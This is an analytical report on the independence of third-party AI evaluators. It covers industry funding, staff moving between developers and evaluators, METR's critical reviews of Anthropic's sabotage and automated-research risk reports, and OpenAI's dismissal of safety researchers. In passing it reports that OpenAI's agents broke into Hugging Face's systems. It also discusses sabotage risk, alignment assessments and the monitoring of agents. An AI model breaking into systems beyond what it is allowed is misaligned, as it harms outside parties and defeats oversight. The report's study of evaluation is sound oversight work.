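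Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for hundreds of millions of dollars of university research through a council with a distinguished scientific board. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Much of that science was good, but it still helped the industry by keeping researchers busy with other questions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have a similar intention, because lawsuits have not forced those companies to release internal documents, as they did with tobacco companies.

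Later studies have measured company involvement on a larger scale:

- *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found an industry conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology. It leaves open whether this affected the results.
- Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, traced the funding of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of them. The typical company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none.
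- *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers by where their authors worked. Problems that arise in high-risk areas after a system's release were the subject of 6 percent of academic papers and 4 percent of corporate ones.

The citation gap does not show that company money makes a paper more influential, since companies may fund stronger teams. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding type explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent. They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it disproportionately cites other company-funded papers, but the same pattern was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers, each citing papers in their own category.

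Their method relies on each paper's acknowledgements, so it misses any funding they omit and usually misses free access to models. Some journals or authors have begun to treat such access as a tie. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) lists free models or computing, alongside grants and shares, as things researchers should declare. The queries for that study cost about $70 and were paid for by a Swiss public grant.

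The closest evidence on how company ties affect the choice of subject comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the work in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that most of that work did not disclose them. Studies with such ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. This is only an association, and scientists who already preferred other subjects may have been more willing to work with the companies. The association resembles the pattern in tobacco research, and several of the largest social media companies also develop AI.

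None of these studies compares what paid and unpaid researchers concluded about the same AI model. Researchers could make such comparisons in medicine because most trials declare their funding and many measure the same outcome for the same kind of drug. AI evaluators use different tests, model versions and amounts of compute, so two reports on one model may disagree for reasons unrelated to funding.

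### How far the comparison carries

Like Gujarat's factories, AI developers choose most of their private evaluators and can drop one that displeases them. Accenture's other business with Anthropic resembles the consulting that accounting firms sold to the companies they audited. Developers could also shop for favorable evaluations, as bond issuers shopped for ratings. Issuers had the most room to do this with complex bonds, and a frontier AI model is at least as hard to judge as a bond.

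METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they examine, so in one respect they are already more independent than Gujarat's auditors were under the old rules, but they depend on developers for access. A Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and under the new rules it could not turn away its assigned auditor. A developer, by contrast, can usually refuse METR access. METR has been restrained in objecting to redactions, as one would expect of an auditor hoping to keep a client, except that METR would be protecting its access rather than a fee.

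A pooled fund for AI evaluators would therefore, on its own, copy only one of Gujarat's four changes. It would stop developers from cutting off an evaluator's fees, but they could still choose a more lenient evaluator or withhold their next model. It might change very little for an evaluator already funded by donations.

The other large difference is that AI has few standards against which anyone could call a report false. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges could measure the same chimney again with the same equipment. AEF-1 sets no limit on a model's scheming or hacking ability. Even a simple number can depend on judgment, as METR found when it more than halved its estimate for GPT-5.4. Nobody could have accused an evaluator of lying if it had published the higher figure, although it would have been mistaken.

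Fabricated results are therefore probably a smaller danger in AI evaluation than in Gujarat, and unconscious bias is probably a larger one. An evaluator who wants to be invited back makes many decisions that can look honest even when they are biased, such as which tests to run, which odd results to pursue and how strongly to word a conclusion. The medical evidence suggests that checking the quality of an evaluation's methods will not catch all of this bias.

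Repeat measurements could still help with the measurable parts. In one way they would be easier than in Gujarat, where the waste water had flowed away by the time the colleges arrived. A stored version of a model stays the same, so a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests months later, provided the developer kept that version and let the team use it.

Even accurate reports would not necessarily make models safer. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator and hardly changed.

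## Hiring, purchase offers and shared circles

An evaluator that accepts no money from developers can still lose staff to them. Those who stay may have worked for the company they are evaluating, own shares in it or hope to get a job there. Even those without such ties may see AI's risks much as the company's employees do.

### Where AI researchers go to work

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who traced industry's growing share of the largest models, also found that about 21 percent of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 percent did in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose eightfold after 2006, far faster than the number of computer science faculty grew.

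"Industry" here means any private employer, so a graduate who joins a bank counts the same as one who joins OpenAI. Universities also trained more AI researchers over the period, so the number choosing other careers fell by less than their share did.

The companies tend to get the stronger researchers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found a growing net flow from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers whose papers had more citations on average were more likely to move, as were those who worked on deep learning, the method behind modern AI models. Movers' citations rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in industry. Companies keeping more of their work private could explain this, but so could researchers moving into management, where they publish less.

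Some researchers leave because universities lack compute, and many leave for money. METR has advertised pay "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)", but the excluded equity can be worth more than the salary. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the $2 trillion valuation it now expects, $100,000 of its shares from that time would be worth more than $3 million, before accounting for shares issued since. Nonprofits have no shares to offer, and government bodies often have salary caps as well. Those caps are one reason Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing AI evaluators might be better off outside government.

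### Moves between companies, evaluators and governments

People move in both directions between developers and evaluators. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and now leads Resolution. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), joined Anthropic in 2025, the same year as Karnofsky.

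Some people move between developers, research centres, funders and evaluators. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at Georgetown's CSET, ran the AI programme at the donor fund Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. His roles don't involve a developer, but they make METR and Transluce less independent of each other than they appear.

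These are individual cases, and a critic looking for a revolving door will naturally pick people who moved between independent groups and developers. The cases show that such moves are common enough to need rules, but they don't show the net flow or whether evaluators who later joined a developer had been more lenient toward it.

### Buying the whole evaluator

A developer can also hire a whole team at once by buying its employer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in summer 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out why the company's models had broken into other systems. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed a possible acquisition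 or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's purchase offer because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own. Mowshowitz, who relays this, takes the refusal as a clue to the founders' motives, and given the price, it is a fairly strong one. But Goodfire then agreed to work inside OpenAI, so OpenAI got some of the help it wanted without owning the company.

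In October 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* (2026). OpenAI also owns Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, according to LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework*. LayerLens, which sells evaluation software and so has a commercial reason to object, complains that a business can now buy its model, its AI agents and the test of those agents from the same company.

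Humanloop, a London company, is the clearest example of how a deal can hurt outside clients. Its software helped businesses evaluate and monitor AI models. Anthropic hired the company's founders and most of its team in August 2025 without buying the product. Humanloop closed its platform the following month, and its customers had to find another tool.

If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire would probably have lost any chance of working for Anthropic or Google, which would be unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary study the internals of an unreleased model. It would also have stopped counting as independent under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Its published papers and any open-source code would have remained available, but OpenAI would have decided what Goodfire's researchers published next.

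An evaluator's legal form affects how easily a developer can buy it. METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could profit from a sale, but a developer can still hire its staff one at a time. Apollo Research and Irregular have venture investors, who normally expect to make money from a sale or a stock market listing. Apollo's independent director could argue against selling to a developer, but the other two board members could outvote the director.

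### Job offers, old jobs and shares

Bak-Coleman sees a gap in AEF-1's employment check. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor, so a person who resigned last week can truthfully answer no.

During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the question about simultaneous employment was correctly answered "no". METR disclosed the talks, so readers can take them into account, but the evaluator still had a reason to avoid annoying a possible future employer. Taking that person off the assessment would have removed that reason.

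Past jobs can also go unmentioned. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that either man slanted anything. Still, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, which would cover both cases. AEF-1 could adopt the same period by changing one question.

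Shares are a bigger temptation than an old job because their value still depends on the company. A former Anthropic employee who joined an evaluator and kept 0.001 percent of the company would hold $20 million in shares at a valuation of $2 trillion. A report that moved the share price by 1 percent would change the value of that holding by $200,000. Few evaluators' salaries could match that. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that former employees have sold their shares. Some surely have, but readers can't tell which ones unless the evaluator publishes a declaration.

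Stosz and colleagues proposed in 2025 that nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own its shares, and Kalkar and colleagues support this rule. It would stop our imaginary employee from evaluating Anthropic, but not obviously from evaluating OpenAI, although a damaging report on OpenAI could make her Anthropic shares more valuable. The same question arises for organisations. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire only to disclose it when reporting on OpenAI.

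The rule could also miss shares that an evaluator has given away. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before starting work, and says that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch this. A catch-all question about anything that might reduce a reader's trust would cover the gift, but only if the evaluator thought to mention it.

### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, which are fixed times during which a person may not work on or for the organisation on the other side.

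This is fairly easy to apply to people who leave a developer. An evaluator can keep a new recruit from OpenAI off its OpenAI projects for a year and give them work on other companies instead.

Moves in the other direction, from evaluators to developers, are harder to restrict. METR and several of the developers are based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop a worker from taking a job elsewhere. An evaluator there can forbid job talks during an assessment but generally can't stop its staff from joining Anthropic afterwards.

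American accounting law restricts the audit firm rather than the employee who leaves it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, a firm may not audit a public company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked on its audit while at that firm within the past year. An auditor can still take such a job, but the company must then find another audit firm.

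Copying this rule for AI could backfire. If METR had to stop evaluating Anthropic whenever Anthropic hired one of METR's evaluators into a senior post, a developer could get rid of a troublesome evaluation organisation by offering one of its staff a very good job. Public companies can turn to another accounting firm, but very few organisations can do METR's work. A safer rule would let the organisation continue and require a second team to review any judgement the departing person had made.

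The same act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would apply this to AI by barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Such a rule would make it hard for Goodfire, whose researchers help OpenAI debug its training runs, to evaluate OpenAI as well.

### A shared outlook

Even an evaluator who holds no shares in a developer, has no job offer from one and has never worked for one may think like the people they evaluate. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and frontier companies' employees, who share friends, professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks (quoted in Kalkar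 and colleagues). The Center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so the criticism comes partly from inside the group it describes.

Critics of the evaluators' work describe similar social ties. The ControlAI adviser who wrote *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* counts himself among a "social cluster" of people worried about extinction from AI, and names Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute as the evaluators best known within it. Funders belong to these circles too. In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff are involved in, or personally close to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants.

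A shared outlook can affect which harms get attention. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation has developed around catastrophic risks and the companies' own models, and pays too little attention to ordinary uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Two of them work at Humane Intelligence, which would benefit from a wider market for evaluation. Their point still holds, because a report on rogue deployments will not help an applicant rejected by a faulty model.

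Sharing the companies' worries doesn't always make an evaluator lenient, however. Someone who thinks a model could kill millions of people has a strong reason to report that it is dangerous, even if the report lowers the value of a friend's shares. One reader replied to the ControlAI adviser that evaluators' work had often helped to get regulations passed and taken seriously. Evaluators are more likely to fail by concentrating on the dangers that worry everyone they know and barely looking for others.

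### How two reviewers can miss the same faults

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared blind spot can cost. Suppose two reviewers examine a model with 100 faults, and each misses 20 percent of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

so together they overlook 4 faults. Now suppose that their misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the two always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault becomes

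0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12.

The two reviewers together now miss 12 faults. One reviewer alone would miss 20, so the second catches 8 of those instead of 16, and half the benefit of a second opinion is lost.

This makes even a less skilled outsider useful. Adding a reviewer who misses half of all faults, but independently of the first, reduces the share of faults that both miss to 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Adding a much more accurate reviewer who thinks like the first reduces it only to 12 percent.

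Adding more like-minded reviewers may barely help. If a ninth of the faults lie where nobody in the group would look, and each reviewer independently misses a tenth of the rest, then each reviewer misses 20 percent of the faults, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5. A group of three or thirty such reviewers would overlook about 11 percent of the faults. Three independent reviewers who each missed 20 percent would together overlook less than 1 percent.

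The reviewers would also have trouble noticing the problem. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Reviewers could estimate the total number of faults in the same way, using the number that both of them found. In the correlated example, each finds 80 faults and 72 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89. Together they have found 88, so they would conclude that they had missed about one fault, when they had missed 12.

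A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure for AI evaluators could be much lower. *9 Judges, 2 Votes* describes a paper by Guneet Kohli that tested AI models as judges of other models' work. The nine judges were worth only about two independent ones because they made the same mistakes on the same items. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 under the usual formula for the effective number of votes. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel in every condition Kohli tested, and better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

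People may differ from one another more than language models do. But evaluators often use AI models to score answers, as the government institutes did in their 2025 test of agents. Two teams from different backgrounds could therefore make the same mistakes if they used the same automated scorer.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a method, based on forensic science, for measuring how reliable human evaluators are. An outside body would slip test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases were tests. If several teams received a model with the same planted faults, the body could also calculate how often the teams missed the same ones. This would need either a developer's help or an open-weight model into which researchers had trained the faults themselves.

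Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluation teams to include people with other kinds of knowledge. They cite a testing framework in which disability rights advocates and people with disabilities help look for failures, and researchers test AI tools in homes and workplaces. Such people might miss a subtle fault in a training run, but they would probably catch some things that a team of machine-learning engineers would miss.

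### What former employees bring

Evaluators have good reason to hire former employees of frontier companies, because few people elsewhere have ever trained a frontier model. Someone who has done so knows which records the company keeps, which tests its staff don't trust and where they tend to cut corners. Without such people, an evaluator would depend more on the company to explain its own systems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise as well as independence, and for now the two requirements often conflict.

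Moves from evaluators to developers may also help. An evaluator who joins a developer can see evidence that no outsider gets and may be able to fix a fault while a model is still in training. If the job would otherwise have gone to someone less careful, the public may be safer. But the company then decides whether anyone outside hears about the faults she finds, and it can reassign or dismiss her. Her old team may also struggle to replace her. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI, and if OpenAI hired one of them, Apollo would lose a sixth of that team.

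The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose rules Bak-Coleman cites, let a guideline panel member with a relevant tie to a company, including a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could likewise let a recent OpenAI employee explain the company's training records and suggest where to look, then leave the conclusions to colleagues with no such tie. This requires enough colleagues without ties who can follow the explanation and tell when it is wrong.

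## What happened when findings were unwelcome

METR is the best case for checking whether evaluators soften their criticism of developers in the hope of being invited back, and how developers react when they don't. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic and OpenAI after seeing their private material, and it dates its publications, so anyone can see what happened after each one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

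Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which was based on drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, agreed with this judgement, so Anthropic had little reason to be unhappy with the result.

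The next review was more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that Anthropic had presented most of its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed most with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, which is the chance that the assessment would catch a misaligned model.

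How much a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment depends on the tests' sensitivity, which is the share of misaligned models they catch. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If the tests catch 95 percent of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If they catch only 30 percent, the chance is still about 7 percent.

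Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. The main disagreement was the same in both reviews.

METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about use of Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so increase the danger, well before it automated the work completely.

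METR publicly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but said Anthropic had not shown it to be true. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

METR published two versions of its May review because Anthropic was going to revise its report. The original review covers the text as METR first received it, and the updated one covers the changes METR expected. METR recommends the original. If it had published only the updated version, readers might never have learned of a mistake that Anthropic fixed after METR pointed it out. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported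 its conclusion.

Anthropic could veto publication of at least one later review or redact any part of its text, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal report, so it was easy to approve. METR expected different terms in future, and its agreement for embedded work gives Anthropic no veto. But if Anthropic had ever vetoed a review, that review could not have disclosed the veto, because it would not have been published.

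### The November findings on Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published two documents that tested Anthropic's tolerance more severely. One reviewed the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic had written that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

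METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, so it could have removed the comparison between its two versions. It let METR publish the comparison even though it made Anthropic's public wording look too reassuring. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes let an evaluator publish something embarrassing that it could have removed.

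The other document was METR's own assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

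To measure the pace of progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the measured acceleration never happened.

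METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, or nearly ten months of the extra year if Anthropic made two years of progress in one.

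METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life", and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR could publish these broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can examine and dispute the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR's account of the bottlenecks, which matter most for what happens next.

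Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because a rival would learn something useful from those figures. The main finding was also less unwelcome because it was consistent with Anthropic's public position. Dario Amodei had already named AI-accelerated research as his first concern when he called for a slowdown in September. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The report is therefore a weak test of how Anthropic would respond to a finding that contradicted that position.

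Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on a potentially more awkward question, how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic cannot have been reacting to one. The only public figure is the company's own estimate that safety took 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July.

METR also disclosed that the evaluator who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the evaluator's work.

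### How people read the report

Most of the reaction was about the speed of AI development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the pace was about twice that of a year earlier and attributed the figure to "an independent monitoring group". NPR reported that the findings worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

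In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the company's safety policy, crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

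Mowshowitz was less surprised by the result, since the companies had been making similar claims themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that he would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them if there would have been no report otherwise. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence was stronger than the published case, and he backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

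His reading may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who haven't seen that evidence can only guess whether it is alarming.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI concerned employees who worked with evaluators. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine internal records. In late August, the two groups published a detailed report on the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. They called the investigation "brief".

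On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Nobody disputes that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the inquiry or that Balesni also worked on it. Neither side has said that Wang did. She had managed a programme on OpenAI's safety team and coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety can catch up.

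The only accounts of what OpenAI told Korbak and Balesni are their own. Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out. Balesni wrote that he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that this implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

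Wang, by contrast, had opened an email meant for an executive. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed her access when she asked. They write that she reported the mistake within minutes.

OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers after a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*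 (2026) reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI came closer to making that link in a statement to another outlet. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests the work with evaluators was part of the complaint, but not all of it.

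The main disagreement is over whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent, that the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They add that Balesni kept his managers informed about his talks with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor, and that he removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a design that is harder to monitor.

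OpenAI has not published the specific violations. An employer can have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, and the three may not know everything the investigation found. METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It may have been using ordinary discretion about a confidential inquiry, but declining would also be prudent for an evaluator that wanted to keep working with OpenAI.

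The letter's larger claim is that the dismissals frightened the remaining colleagues. So far the only evidence for this is the testimony of the people who lost their jobs. The claim is plausible, though, and could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An employee who hears that METR's contact was dismissed for how he spoke to METR, but doesn't know the details, has a reason to tell the next evaluator less.

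Clear rules would help, and the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators. Under its later arrangement with Apollo, evaluators mainly speak to pre-approved staff. This may reassure those staff, but other employees could easily take it as a warning.

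### Whether critics lost access

METR does not seem to have lost access to either company over its critical reports. The table draws mainly on METR's dated list of its publications.

| METR's criticism | Company | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026: doubts about the alignment assessment | Anthropic | 26 March: METR published a test of the company's monitoring of its AI agents |
| 26 March: new weaknesses in that monitoring | Anthropic | 8 May: METR reviewed another risk report |
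| 8 May: inadequate evidence on automated research | Anthropic | 22 September: METR published its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5; 15 October: Anthropic announced employee-like access |
| Late August: the Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | 16 November: OpenAI named METR as an embedded evaluator |
| 22 October: new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | OpenAI | 16 November: the same announcement |

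Publication dates can be misleading, because a company may have agreed to the next piece of work before it saw the criticism. METR's monitoring test, published on 26 March, took three weeks, so it must have started before the 12 March review came out. The test published in October covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, which suggests OpenAI had granted access well before it dismissed Korbak. The announcements of 15 October and 16 November are better evidence, because by then both companies had read several critical reports, and each still chose METR for closer work.

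There are very few documented cases of a developer refusing, delaying or narrowing access because of criticism. In the clearest case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator produced plagiarised images, but he was an ordinary account holder with no testing agreement. Adan and colleagues found no case of a company withdrawing research credits over an unwelcome result.

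In their October letter, the three former OpenAI employees said they feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. METR stayed in OpenAI's embedded programme. The access was narrower than Sam Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that criticism was the reason, and worries about trade secrets would explain it equally well.

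Five criticisms without a loss of access are also too few to show that developers rarely retaliate. If a company cut off its critics 45 percent of the time, the chance that none of the five would lead to a loss of access would be 0.55^5, or about 5 percent. If it did so a third of the time, the chance would be about 13 percent. All five cases also involve METR. Journalists would notice if a developer excluded METR, but it could stop inviting a lesser-known evaluator without anyone asking why.

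### What never gets published

More cases of this kind would not settle the question, because evaluators consider the developer's likely reaction when they decide what to publish. Suppose evaluators have 100 embarrassing findings, and the developer would tolerate the publication of 80 but punish the publication of the other 20. If the evaluators correctly guess which 20 and withhold them, the public sees 80 criticisms and no punishments. The public would see the same thing if the developer tolerated all criticism and the evaluators had found only those 80.

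The public also doesn't see the projects that evaluators decline or never propose. METR has said that it left some unflattering claims out of its spring report on four companies. Such disclosures are rare, and the public knows about this one only because METR volunteered it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

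In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who went on to study the industry's power, compared technology companies' influence over AI research with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. She argued that companies do not have to censor researchers who need their data and computing power, because those researchers can see for themselves which work would put that support at risk.

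This argument fits the calm record of METR's dealings with the companies, but it would also fit a record full of punished critics, so neither would be strong evidence for it. Testing it requires knowing what researchers wanted to ask before they adjusted to the company.

The usual reply is that an evaluator's reputation depends on publishing bad news. METR's agreement that a risk is low helps Anthropic only if readers believe METR would have said so if it disagreed. The May review makes METR's other agreements more believable. Criticism has not obviously hurt METR with donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, a period that included several of the critical reports.

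The reply is convincing for evaluators that already have a reputation to protect, but a new firm looking for its first invitation has much less to lose by being agreeable. Omissions also damage an evaluator's reputation only if they come to light, so an evaluator could harshly criticize a company's survey methods while avoiding a subject that might end the relationship. Standard & Poor's also had a reputation to protect, but its ratings became more generous once bond issuers were paying for them.

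### Records that would separate the two explanations

Better records could show how often each explanation holds. METR has already published partial versions of some of them.

| Record | Existing example | What would suggest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the evaluator planned to ask, lodged with a third party before access begins | METR's disclosure of the dropped compute check | Awkward questions disappear, or later plans become milder |
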